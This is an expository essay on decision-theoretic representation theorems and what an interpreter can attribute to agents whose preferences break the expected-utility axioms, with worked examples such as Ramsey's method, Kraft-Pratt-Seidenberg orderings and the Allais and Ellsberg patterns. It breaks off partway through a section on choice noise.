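# Attributing beliefs and desires to an agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility

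## What a representation theorem says and how interpreters use it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its preferences, especially when the agent does not know what each option will lead to. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak distinguishes two philosophical uses of it. In the normative use, a theorist asks what someone ought to prefer or do. In the interpretive use, the theorist infers a person's beliefs and desires from their actual preferences.

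Representation theorems seem to let an interpreter work backwards from a person's preferences to their beliefs and desires. These theorems show that if preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, there are degrees of belief and desire that reproduce those preferences by a fixed formula. Real people violate the axioms, though, so the theorems don't apply to them. Understanding how the method works when the axioms hold helps show what an interpreter can still attribute to people who violate them.

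### Acts, outcomes and expected utility

A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control. An outcome is something the agent cares about for its own sake. An act is an option that yields a definite outcome in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a small example, a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
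|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The walker's credence in a state is her degree of belief that it obtains. The numbers in the cells are utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state that yields it:

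EU(act) = p(state 1) × u(outcome in state 1) + p(state 2) × u(outcome in state 2) + …

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If she maximises expected utility, she prefers to take it. Expected utility is then her decision rule, the formula that derives her preferences from her credences and utilities.

If the utilities are instead 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the preference reverses. Utilities must therefore represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. In the first version, encumbered lies halfway up from wet to free, and in the second it lies only a third of the way up. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so doubling all the utilities in the table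 and adding 5 would leave every preference unchanged.

### The axioms and the theorem

An agent's preferences are her rankings of one option as at least as good as another. She strictly prefers A to B if she ranks A at least as good as B but does not rank B at least as good as A. She is indifferent between them if she ranks each at least as good as the other.

The theorem relies mainly on four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out in the form John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave them in 1944. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if she ranks B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she ranks C at least as good as A. Independence requires that if two lotteries give the same prize with the same chance, her ranking of them does not depend on what that prize is. For acts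 whose outcomes depend on states, the corresponding axiom is the sure-thing principle, which requires her to ignore any state in which both acts give the same outcome. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. This rules out prizes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. People who balk at this when A is death and C is ten dollars will still accept a small risk of death by crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

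Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries with known chances satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Their theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it yields no credences. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used a longer list of axioms to derive both a utility function and a single probability function over events from preferences over acts alone.

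Many other theorems followed, with different axioms and different formulas. Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* gives the pattern they share. If an agent's preferences over some domain of options satisfy the axioms, the agent can be represented as following a certain assumed decision rule over that domain, with a credence function and a utility function of a certain assumed form. Only one such pair of functions exists, apart from the free choice of zero and unit for utility. Some theorems don't narrow the candidates to a single pair. The one for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory leaves a family of pairs, which can differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

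The probability function in Savage's theorem is unique only among those that represent the agent's preferences when used in the expected utility formula. The theorist assumes from the start that the agent's beliefs take the form of a probability function and that she combines them with her desires according to that formula. The proof gives no reason to think either assumption is true.

### Ramsey's measurement

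Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, found a way to derive credences from preferences in 1926, well before Savage. He faced a difficulty that *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes as the simultaneous determination of belief and desire. If someone turns down a bet on rain, we can't tell from that choice alone whether she thinks rain is unlikely or doesn't much want the prize.

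Ramsey's way out was to begin with an event that the agent does not care about in itself, in his phrase an "ethically neutral" one. Take an agent called Ruth, who satisfies the axioms and has no feelings about how a coin lands. She is indifferent between a bet that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails and the same bet with the sides reversed. If her credence in heads is p and her credence in tails is 1 − p, then

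p × u(£100) + (1 − p) × u(£0) = p × u(£0) + (1 − p) × u(£100).

Since Ruth prefers £100 to nothing, this holds only if p is 1/2. The interpreter has now found one of her credences without needing to know how much she likes money.

Once the interpreter has found a half-and-half event, they can build a utility scale, starting with u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1. Ruth is indifferent between £30 for certain and a coin bet on £100 or nothing, so u(£30) = 0.5. She is indifferent between £60 for certain and a coin bet on £100 or £30, so u(£60) = 0.75. She is also indifferent between £12 for certain and a coin bet on £30 or nothing, so u(£12) = 0.25.

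Other credences follow. Let b be a better prize, w a worse one, and m something in between. If the agent is indifferent between m for certain and a bet that gives b if event E occurs and w otherwise, then by the expected utility formula

u(m) = p(E) × u(b) + (1 − p(E)) × u(w),

and rearranging gives

p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

Ruth is indifferent between £60 for certain and a bet that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Her utilities for £0, £12, £60 and £100 are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, so her credence in rain is (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.75. The opposite bet, £100 if it stays dry, is worth £12 to her, so her credence in a dry day is 0.25, and the two credences add up to 1.

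An interpreter who skipped the middle step and treated pounds as utilities would have assigned Ruth probabilities of 0.60 for rain and 0.12 for a dry day. Because these don't sum to 1, the interpreter would have concluded that her beliefs were incoherent, when she merely had a normal attitude to money.

The result should also not depend on which prizes the interpreter uses. Suppose a coin bet on £30 or £12 is worth £20 to Ruth, which puts u(£20) at 0.375. A bet that pays £30 on rain and nothing otherwise should then also be worth £20 to her, because 0.375 / 0.5 is again 0.75. If she valued it at £12 instead, the same formula would give a credence of 0.5, which conflicts with the earlier 0.75. The axioms exclude such conflicts. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* describes their role in Ramsey's proposal as characterising the preferences to which the measurement applies.

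The formula further assumes that credences in an event and in its negation sum to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out. The total of 0.75 and 0.25 therefore shows that Ruth's preferences fit this assumption, but it doesn't independently prove that beliefs in general must satisfy it. The formula also requires that the prize be worth the same to the agent whether or not E occurs. If the prize had been an umbrella, Ruth would have valued it more on a wet day, and the calculation would have overstated her credence in rain.

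Savage began without a full utility scale, by comparing test acts, which are bets that pay a better prize if an event occurs and a worse one otherwise. If Ruth would rather stake £100 on rain than on a home win in Saturday's match, she has a higher credence in rain than in a home win. One of Savage's axioms requires that this preference stay the same when the prizes change. Another requires that she prefer some outcomes to others, because if she were indifferent between all outcomes, she would be indifferent between all bets, and her betting preferences would carry no information about her beliefs. Axioms of this second kind require enough variety in the agent's preferences or options to make the measurement possible.

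All of this takes Ruth's preferences as known, but Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, doubts that choices reveal preferences. Watching someone choose from a hundred options shows at most which one she ranks top. To learn how she ranks any two of the others, the interpreter has to work out what she would choose if only those two were available. But learning that she had only those two options would probably change her beliefs, so what she would choose then is a poor guide to what she prefers now. Elliott concludes that the theorems may help to explain credences and utilities in terms of preferences, which are themselves states of mind, but that they do not allow an interpreter to infer beliefs and desires from choices alone.

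### Why interpreters wanted a theorem

Ramsey's own aim was to measure degrees of belief. According to Buchak, the prevailing view in 1926 was that they had no place in a philosophical theory unless someone could measure them through behaviour. Ramsey proposed to measure a belief by how far the person would act on it in hypothetical circumstances. Savage went further and used an agent's preferences between bets to define what it means for one event to be more probable than another for her.

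In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson treated measurement as part of a larger task he called radical interpretation, which meant working out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together from behaviour. One of his constraints linked beliefs and desires to action, and David Lewis later spelled it out as expected utility maximisation. In the 1990s, Patrick Maher gave a representation theorem a central place in an account of what it is to have a degree of belief.

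This history includes two views of how preferences relate to credences and utilities. Constructivism is the view that preferences define credences and utilities. For a constructivist, to have a credence of 0.75 in rain just is to have preferences like Ruth's, and the theorem shows that this definition gives only one answer. *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts* (Cozic and Hill 2015) examines the claim that the theorems define decision theory's concepts. Realism is the view that credences and utilities are states of the agent that preferences only help to measure, roughly as a thermometer measures a temperature that would be there without it.

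Constructivists can think that credences are real. Buchak counts functionalists as constructivists because they hold that utility is what it is partly because of its role in producing preferences. Functionalists also hold that utility is psychologically real. Ramsey seems to have changed his view in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, which replaced his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability with one on which it is a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

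If an agent violates an axiom, a constructivist whose definition begins "if the preferences satisfy the axioms" has no definition that applies to her, and must either extend it or deny that she has credences. A realist loses only a way to measure her credences and utilities. Realism also makes better sense of the criticism that someone failed to maximise her own expected utility, which assumes, as Buchak notes, that she has utilities even where her preferences do not follow them. But the realist must explain why the numbers a theorem produces should match anything in the agent's head. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, finds no indication in the theorems that they must. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, go further and deny that representation theorems can characterise degrees of belief and utilities at all.

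### From representation to attribution

To say that Ruth is representable as having a credence of 0.75 in rain is to report a piece of mathematics about her preferences. To say that she has that credence is an attribution, a claim about Ruth. Elliott's paper on frequently irrational agents reconstructs the argument that would carry an interpreter from one to the other. Apart from the theorem itself, and the harmless principle that anyone who does follow a rule is representable as following it, the argument needs four premises:

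1. Under certain conditions, the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. Under those conditions, she really follows the decision rule.
3. Under those conditions, her credences and utilities have the assumed form.
4. The credences and utilities she would have under those conditions are, at least approximately, the ones she actually has.

If all four premises are true, the agent has roughly the credences and utilities given by the theorem. Each premise is an empirical claim that no theorem proves.

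Ruth's preferences might fit the expected utility formula even if she does not follow it. She might arrive at them in some other way, from credences with a different structure, and the theorem would still hold of her. Elliott allows that an interpreter might instead use inference to the best explanation, arguing that Ruth's preferences fit the formula because she follows it. This is closer to how people reason about one another, but the interpreter must still show that someone could plausibly follow the rule, since otherwise it could not explain her preferences.

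Some of the assumed form is only notation, such as whether credences run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Other parts are substantive assumptions about the agent. Savage admits only probability functions as credences, and his set-up fixes in advance which acts the agent thinks are open to her, which states she takes to be independent of her choice, and which differences between outcomes matter to her. An interpreter who gets any of these wrong can still obtain a unique answer.

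The fourth premise limits how far the interpreter may idealise. Asking what Ruth would prefer if she were sober and had time to think seems safe, since neither change has to affect how likely she thinks rain is. Elliott also counts risk neutrality among the possible conditions, which seems less safe. If a person's caution about gambles is connected to how much she wants the things at stake, removing the caution may also change how much she wants them.

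Elliott writes that, in the best case, the conditions would be ordinary, and anyone whose mind was working properly would satisfy the axioms, follow the rule and have attitudes of the required form. No existing theorem comes close to this. The theorems philosophers usually cite suit what he calls "hyperrational angels", who have perfectly coherent and infinitely precise credences.

Idealisation lets interpreters attribute credences and utilities to some agents who violate the axioms. Suppose Ruth breaks an axiom at midnight but would not break it the next morning. If her credences and utilities would be the same at both times, and the other premises hold, the interpreter can measure them in the morning and attribute them to her at midnight. If she would break the axiom in the morning too, the first premise is false and the argument establishes nothing about her. She may still have credences,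 since an argument with a false premise can have a true conclusion.

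## What follows when an axiom fails

When an interpreter finds that someone breaks an axiom, it is tempting to conclude that she has no credences or utilities. That conclusion runs together three claims:

- If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, they have an expected utility representation.
- If an agent's preferences have an expected utility representation, they satisfy the necessary axioms.
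- If an agent's preferences have no expected utility representation, she has no beliefs and desires.

Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, state Savage's theorem as a conditional. If a preference relation satisfies his postulates, it can be represented by a probability and a utility function. The theorem implies nothing about someone who violates the postulates, so it doesn't rule out representing that person's preferences in the same way.

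To show that Ruth has no expected utility representation, an interpreter must show that having one implies an axiom she violates. Suppose she prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo, Oslo to Lima, and Lima to Rome. A representation would need u(Rome) > u(Oslo) > u(Lima) > u(Rome), which no numbers satisfy. Any agent with a representation has transitive preferences, so Ruth doesn't have one.

No theorem shows that Ruth has no beliefs or desires. That conclusion also requires a strict form of constructivism, on which having credences and utilities just is being representable as an expected utility maximiser. A constructivist could choose a less strict definition. If Ruth's preferences among test acts alone define which events she thinks more likely, she still has those beliefs despite the cycle in her preferences among holidays. Realists reject constructivism altogether.

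Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, finds it implausible that people who violate the axioms have no credences. His example is Ann, whose preferences among gambles for millions of dollars break the independence axiom. She presumably used her beliefs about the chances to form those preferences, so it would be odd to conclude from the preferences that she has no such beliefs. Strict constructivists can reject this argument, since they think Ann had no beliefs independent of her preferences, and so none she could have used to form them. But they then have to give up the ordinary explanation of why she ranked the gambles as she did.

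### Necessary and structural axioms

A necessary axiom is one that every agent with an expected utility representation must satisfy. A structural axiom requires a rich enough set of options or events, and an agent can violate it and still have such a representation.

All four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are necessary for an agent's preferences to be represented by expected utility. If the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Independence holds because a prize that two lotteries give with the same chance adds the same amount to both sums and can't affect which is larger. For continuity, suppose A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.75 and 0. A gamble with a 75 per cent chance of A and a 25 per cent chance of C has an expected utility of 0.75, so the agent is indifferent between it and B, as continuity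 requires. No utility function that uses ordinary numbers fits an agent who violates continuity.

The theory's set-up makes a structural assumption, that the agent has preferences over every lottery on the prizes. If someone prefers £100 to £30 and £30 to nothing but has no preferences about gambles, any three utilities in that order will fit her preferences.

Savage's list is more mixed. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, divides it into seven requirements. Ordering combines completeness with transitivity, and the sure-thing principle takes the place of independence. The probability principle is the requirement that a change of prizes not alter which event the agent would rather bet on, and non-triviality is the requirement that she strictly prefer some act to another. The remaining three are:

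- Full range of acts: the agent's preferences cover every possible assignment of outcomes to states.
- State independence: she ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event she supposes to have occurred, unless she treats the event as impossible.
- Richness: if she prefers one act to another, then for any outcome the states divide into finitely many events, each so minor that putting that outcome into either act on that event leaves her preference unchanged.

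The philosopher Patrick Suppes counted only non-triviality and richness as structural, because an expected utility representation implies neither. According to Bradley, James Joyce also counts the full range of acts and completeness as structural, which also require the agent to have a great many preferences. Completeness is still necessary for a standard representation, because any two expected utilities can be compared, but it isn't necessary if the interpreter settles for a set of credence functions.

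State independence and the probability principle are necessary only for representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. Bradley describes someone who prefers £100 to a case of wine but would prefer the wine if inflation were high. An interpreter could let the utility of £100 vary with inflation, but the person's preferences would then fix only the product of credence and utility in each state. A product of 0.3 could come from a credence of 0.5 and a utility of 0.6, or from a credence of 0.75 and a utility of 0.4.

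It is odd to require anyone to have preferences about the full range of acts. One outcome of life insurance is "paid and dead", and Savage's theory requires preferences about acts that produce this outcome in states where the agent is alive. When the economist Robert Aumann objected to this requirement in 1971, Savage replied that such acts are like construction lines in geometry. But someone who has no preferences about them violates the axiom without any conflict in her beliefs or desires.

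Some authors state Savage's theorem as "if and only if", which would seem to make every axiom necessary. They can do so because their conclusion also requires a utility function that isn't constant and a probability function that is infinitely divisible, which means that any event with a positive probability contains events with any smaller probability. An agent with such a representation satisfies the richness axiom. Suppose, for example, that two acts differ in expected utility by 0.1, and that replacing an outcome can change the utility in a state by at most 10. The interpreter can divide the states into 200 events with a probability of 0.005 each. Replacing the outcome on one of these events changes an act's expected utility by at most 0.05, which is too little to reverse the preference. A failure of richness therefore rules out only those expected utility representations whose probability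 function is infinitely divisible.

### A harmless failure

Omar considers only two states, rain and dry, and two prizes, $0 and $1. That gives four acts, which he ranks strictly in the order shown in this table. His utilities for $0 and $1 are 0 and 1, and p is his credence in rain.

| Act | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| $1 whatever the weather | 1 |
| $1 if it rains | p |
| $1 if it stays dry | 1 − p |
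| $0 whatever the weather | 0 |

Omar fails the richness axiom. He prefers a bet that pays $1 in the dry state to nothing, but however the interpreter divides the states, one part contains the dry state. Replacing the prize on that part with $0 makes the bet worthless, so the preference disappears. Anyone who satisfies Savage's other axioms but distinguishes only finitely many states fails in the same way, and this presumably includes every real person. Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, emphasises this interplay between realistic decision structures and the structural axioms that make the mathematics easier.

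Omar still has an expected utility representation, but no longer a unique one. His ranking requires 1 > p > 1 − p > 0, which every p strictly between 1/2 and 1 satisfies. The interpreter can attribute to him the belief that rain is more likely than not, but has no basis for choosing between a credence of 0.6 and one of 0.9.

More events would narrow the range. Suppose the interpreter introduces a draw from ten tickets that Omar thinks equally likely to win. He would rather have the dollar on rain than on tickets 1 to 7, but would rather have it on tickets 1 to 8 than on rain. His credence in rain is then between 0.7 and 0.8, and a draw from a thousand tickets could give a much narrower range. The richness axiom guarantees that there are always finer events for the interpreter to use. More prizes can also narrow the range. Ruth's bets involved only the weather and a coin, but she had preferences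 about many sums of money, and these were enough to fix her credence in rain at 0.75.

In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce treats some structural axioms as conditions on how an agent's preferences could be extended. On this reading, richness requires only that Omar's preferences could be extended to cover a thousand tickets without breaking the other axioms, even if he has never thought about the tickets. Such an extension exists for each p between 1/2 and 1. Joyce denies that every structural requirement can be weakened this way. Savage relies on acts that yield the same outcome in every state, and Peter Fishburn's theory relies on acts that can offset any good or bad event. But no act could make someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life and a thousand years of peace.

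When non-triviality fails, an agent's preferences provide even less evidence about her beliefs. If she is indifferent between all acts, a constant utility function represents her preferences with any credences. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, describes two people in a state of nirvana who are indifferent to everything but disagree about which events are more likely. A realist can accept this description, and if it is coherent, people can have beliefs that their preferences don't reflect.

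### A failure that rules out every probability

Comparisons of likelihood can also fail to fit any probability function, even when they look perfectly orderly. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, proposed five conditions for an agent's judgements about which events are at least as likely as which. Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, set them out for a finite set of states:

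1. The event that contains every state is more likely than the impossible event.
2. No event is less likely than the impossible event.
3. The agent can compare any two events.
4. Her comparisons are transitive.
5. Adding the same non-overlapping event to both sides of a comparison leaves it unchanged.

Every probability function satisfies these conditions. De Finetti conjectured that, conversely, every ordering that met them would fit some probability function. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five states.

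Ines makes these four judgements, with the inequality that each one would impose on a probability function:

| Judged less likely | Judged more likely | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| {4} | {1,3} | p₄ < p₁ + p₃ |
| {2,3} | {1,4} | p₂ + p₃ < p₁ + p₄ |
| {1,5} | {3,4} | p₁ + p₅ < p₃ + p₄ |
| {1,3,4} | {2,5} | p₁ + p₃ + p₄ < p₂ + p₅ |

Adding the inequalities in the first three rows gives

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ < 2p₁ + 2p₃ + 2p₄,

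and subtracting p₁ + p₃ + p₄ from both sides leaves

p₂ + p₅ < p₁ + p₃ + p₄.

This contradicts the last row, so no probability function fits all four judgements.

A construction with weights shows that someone could make these judgements and still satisfy de Finetti's conditions. Suppose states 1 to 5 have weights 4, 6, 10, 13 and 18, and all events are ordered by total weight. Dividing each weight by 51 gives a probability function that matches this ordering, so the ordering satisfies every condition. It agrees with the first three rows, since 13 < 14, 16 < 17 and 22 < 23, but disagrees with the last, because {2,5} weighs 24 and {1,3,4} weighs 27. No other event weighs between 24 and 27, so these two are next to each other in the ordering, and swapping them gives a complete ordering that Ines could have. The swap preserves transitivity because nothing lies between the two events. It also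 preserves the condition about adding events, because the two events together contain all five states, which leaves nothing to add to both.

If Ines bets only for $0 or $1 and always prefers the dollar on the event she thinks more likely, she satisfies all of Savage's axioms except richness, and so does Omar. Many probability functions fit Omar's preferences but none fits hers, so an interpreter who learns only that someone fails the richness axiom can't tell whether a representation exists. The interpreter can extend Omar's preferences to finer events so that they satisfy all the axioms, but can't do the same for Ines's. If her extended preferences satisfied the axioms, Savage's theorem would give a probability function for the larger set of events, and that function would also have to fit her preferences over the original five states, which is impossible.

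Ines's problem can't arise with fewer than five states. According to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011), de Finetti's conditions guarantee a probability function in those cases. With five states, some orderings have no probability function that fits exactly, but each has one that almost agrees with it. Such a function never reverses a judgement, but it may turn a strict one into a tie. For Ines, the credences 1/16, 2/16, 3/16, 4/16 and 6/16 almost agree. They give {2,5} and {1,3,4} a probability of 1/2 each, and they also turn the other three judgements in the table into ties. With six states, some orderings don't even have a probability function that almost agrees with them.

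### Scott's condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also worked out what de Finetti's conditions lacked, and in 1964 the logician Dana Scott stated it more simply. His condition concerns two lists of events of the same length, chosen so that whichever state obtains, the same number of events occur from each list. If the agent thinks that each event in one list is at least as likely as its partner in the other, she must think that the two events in every pair are equally likely. For a finite set of states, some probability function exactly matches her comparisons if and only if they satisfy this condition and the first three of de Finetti's.

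Ines violates it. Her more likely events are {1,3}, {1,4}, {3,4} and {2,5}, and her less likely events are {4}, {2,3}, {1,5} and {1,3,4}. States 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice in both lists, and states 2 and 5 each appear once. Dollar bets on all the events in the first list would therefore pay the same total in every state as dollar bets on all the events in the second. Yet Ines thinks each event in the first list is strictly more likely than the corresponding event in the second.

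In the proof, as Konek explains it, an agent who thinks X at least as likely as Y is willing to accept a gamble that pays 1 if X occurs and costs 1 if Y occurs. Adding such gambles together in any amounts produces one collection of gambles. The agent should reject the gamble if she thinks X strictly less likely than Y, and mixtures of these rejected gambles form a second collection. If the same gamble appears in both collections, no probability function fits her judgements, since the gamble's expected value would have to be both negative and not negative. If no gamble appears in both, then by a result in geometry a flat surface separates the collections. Distance from this surface gives each gamble an expected value, and the probability of X is the expected value of a gamble that pays 1 if X occurs.

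Scott's condition covers lists of every finite length, and *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes the result as an infinite list of axioms. For orderings without ties, lists of two or three events add nothing to de Finetti's requirements, and the first new requirements come from lists of four. An interpreter who checks only that someone's comparisons are transitive and additive could therefore miss an inconsistency like Ines's. Ines still has beliefs in an ordinary sense. For example, she thinks {1,3} more likely than {4}, and she bets accordingly. But no numerical credences that obey the laws of probability reproduce all her comparisons.

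### One violation and the remaining preferences

An axiom such as transitivity applies to every set of three acts in the domain, so a single counterexample makes it false. A theorem that assumes the axiom then guarantees nothing about any of the agent's preferences, even those unrelated to the counterexample. If the axiom is necessary for a representation, the interpreter can also infer that no representation fits all the preferences, though one might still fit nearly all of them.

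Ines's five states give 32 events and 496 pairs of events to compare. The probability function built from the weights 4, 6, 10, 13 and 18 agrees with her on 495 of these pairs and disagrees only on how {1,3,4} compares with {2,5}. It would be strange to discard the 495 comparisons as evidence of her beliefs because of that one disagreement.

Leaving out the troublesome preference doesn't always make Savage's theorem apply. If the interpreter removes Ines's comparison of {1,3,4} and {2,5}, a probability function fits everything that remains, but her preferences are now incomplete, so the theorem still doesn't apply. Ruth's case is easier because the interpreter can remove Rome, Oslo and Lima, along with every act that might lead to them, and still have a full range of bets for money. The calculation that gave her a credence of 0.75 in rain used only such bets, so the cycle among the holidays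 doesn't directly undermine it. The calculation still needs its own justification, and some theorems cover only part of an agent's preferences.

A violation matters more when it involves the preferences used to measure the agent's beliefs or desires. If Ruth's bets implied a credence in rain of 0.75 with one pair of prizes and 0.5 with another, the interpreter could not ignore the conflict, because both figures come from bets on rain. Excluding either pair of prizes would leave a single credence, but its value would depend on which pair the interpreter excluded.

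The table shows what follows when an agent violates one axiom but satisfies the others. Uniqueness applies only when a representation exists.

| Axiom | Existence of a representation | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (both theories) | No standard representation; a set of functions may fit | The set may leave a range of values |
| Transitivity (both) | None | Does not arise |
| Independence (von Neumann and Morgenstern) | None with expected utility; another decision rule may fit | Depends on the other rule |
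| Continuity (von Neumann and Morgenstern) | None with ordinary numbers as utilities | Does not arise |
| Full range of lotteries or acts (both) | May exist | Utilities, and in Savage's theory credences, may be only partly fixed |
| Sure-thing principle (Savage) | None with expected utility; another decision rule may fit | Depends on the other rule |
| State independence (Savage) | None with the same utilities in every state; one with varying utilities may exist | Varying utilities leave credences unfixed |
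| Probability principle (Savage) | As for state independence | As for state independence |
| Non-triviality (Savage) | Exists, with constant utility | Any credences fit |
| Richness (Savage) | May exist, as for Omar, or not, as for Ines | Credences may have a range, as for Omar, or exact values if prizes vary enough, as for Ruth |
| Scott's condition (comparisons of likelihood) | No probability function fits all the comparisons | Does not arise |

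## Checking that the violation is real

An interpreter observes an agent's choices, which can violate an axiom even when the agent's preferences satisfy it. Suppose Ruth chooses Rome over Oslo, Oslo over Lima and Lima over Rome. She may have a settled preference in each case and would choose the same way again. She may have made a mistake, such as misreading the price of the Lima trip, and would change that choice if someone pointed it out. Or her choices may vary from day to day, and the interpreter happened to observe a cycle. The cycle shows that her preferences violate transitivity only if they are settled.

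Whether a choice counts as a slip depends partly on what a preference is. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, take preferences to encode dispositions to behave, but they note that a preference could instead be a state of mind independent of behaviour. On the first view, someone who always gives in when offered a cigarette prefers to smoke. On the second, she may prefer not to smoke but repeatedly fail to act on that preference.

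### Patterns that seem to break the axioms

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make and no expected utility maximiser could make. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5m | $0 |

In Neth's example, Ann strictly prefers A to B and D to C. Let u($0) = 0, u($1m) = 1 and u($5m) = x. The expected utility of A is 1 and that of B is 0.89 + 0.10x, so preferring A requires x < 1.1. The expected utility of C is 0.11 and that of D is 0.10x, so preferring D requires x > 1.1, and no value of x meets both conditions.

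Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so independence requires Ann to ignore them. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Ann knows the chances, so the conflict doesn't come from her credences. But the proof assumes that $0 is equally bad for her in B and in D, which may be false if she would regret passing up a certain million.

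Allais also described a simpler pattern, the common ratio effect. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 version, people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. The second pair cuts each chance of winning to a quarter, which multiplies both expected utilities by 0.25, so an expected utility maximiser who takes the safer option in the first pair also takes it in the second. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects took the certain $3,000, but 65 per cent took the riskier option in the second pair.

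Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described a pattern in 1961 that does concern credences. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather stake $100 on red than on black, but would rather stake it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". These bets are test acts, so a probability function that fitted them would need

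p(red) > p(black) and p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow).

Subtracting p(yellow) from both sides of the second inequality gives p(black) > p(red), which contradicts the first, so no probability function fits these preferences, whatever the person's utility for money. They also violate de Finetti's condition about adding events, which even Ines satisfied. Ellsberg's own evidence was informal, but later experimenters have often found the same pattern.

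The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered another pattern, called preference reversal, in 1971. One bet offers a good chance of a modest prize, say a 90 per cent chance of $10, and the other a smaller chance of a bigger prize, say a 20 per cent chance of $45. Someone chooses the 90 per cent bet, but when she prices the bets separately, she values it at $8 and the 20 per cent bet at $11. If her choice and her prices both reveal her preferences, those preferences run in a circle, because she prefers the 90 per cent bet to the 20 per cent bet, values the 20 per cent bet the same as $11, prefers $11 to $8, and values $8 the same as the 90 per cent bet.

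People make this reversal more often than the opposite one, so experimenters have mostly treated it as more than random error. But Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) allowed for preferences that vary at random and found that intransitive choice does not explain most of the phenomenon. People were highly regular both when they chose and when they priced. Before attributing a cycle to anyone, an interpreter should therefore suspect that choosing and pricing produce different rankings. This also affects Ramsey's method, because Ruth's credence of 0.75 in rain came from sums of money that she valued as much as particular bets, and direct choices between bets might have given a different figure.

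Some people even choose an option that is worse by any standard they are likely to accept. Neth describes an experiment that Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete published in 1998, with these two lotteries:

- Lottery E: a 5 per cent chance of $12, a 5 per cent chance of $14 and a 90 per cent chance of $96.
- Lottery F: a 10 per cent chance of $12, a 5 per cent chance of $90 and an 85 per cent chance of $96.

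Most subjects chose F. Yet E gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount:

| Chance of winning at least | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 100% | 100% |
| $14 | 95% | 90% |
| $90 | 90% | 90% |
| $96 | 90% | 85% |

E therefore stochastically dominates F. The expected utility of E minus that of F is 0.05 × (u($14) − u($12)) + 0.05 × (u($96) − u($90)), which is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less. An interpreter who took the choice of F at face value would have to conclude that the person sometimes prefers less money. Neth's explanation, that people rely on quick but imperfect rules of thumb, is much easier to believe. F has two large prizes and E has only one, which may mislead someone who doesn't add up the chances.

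### How noise can imitate a violation

People often answer the same question differently when asked again, and they make more errors when two options are close in value. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues explain how this pattern could produce a common ratio effect in people whose preferences fit expected utility.

Suppose Sam maximises expected utility, except for occasional errors, and his utilities for $0, $3,000 and $4,000 are 0, 0.9 and 1. He prefers the safer option in both of Kahneman and Tversky's pairs, but by different amounts:

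| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scaled down | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.025 |

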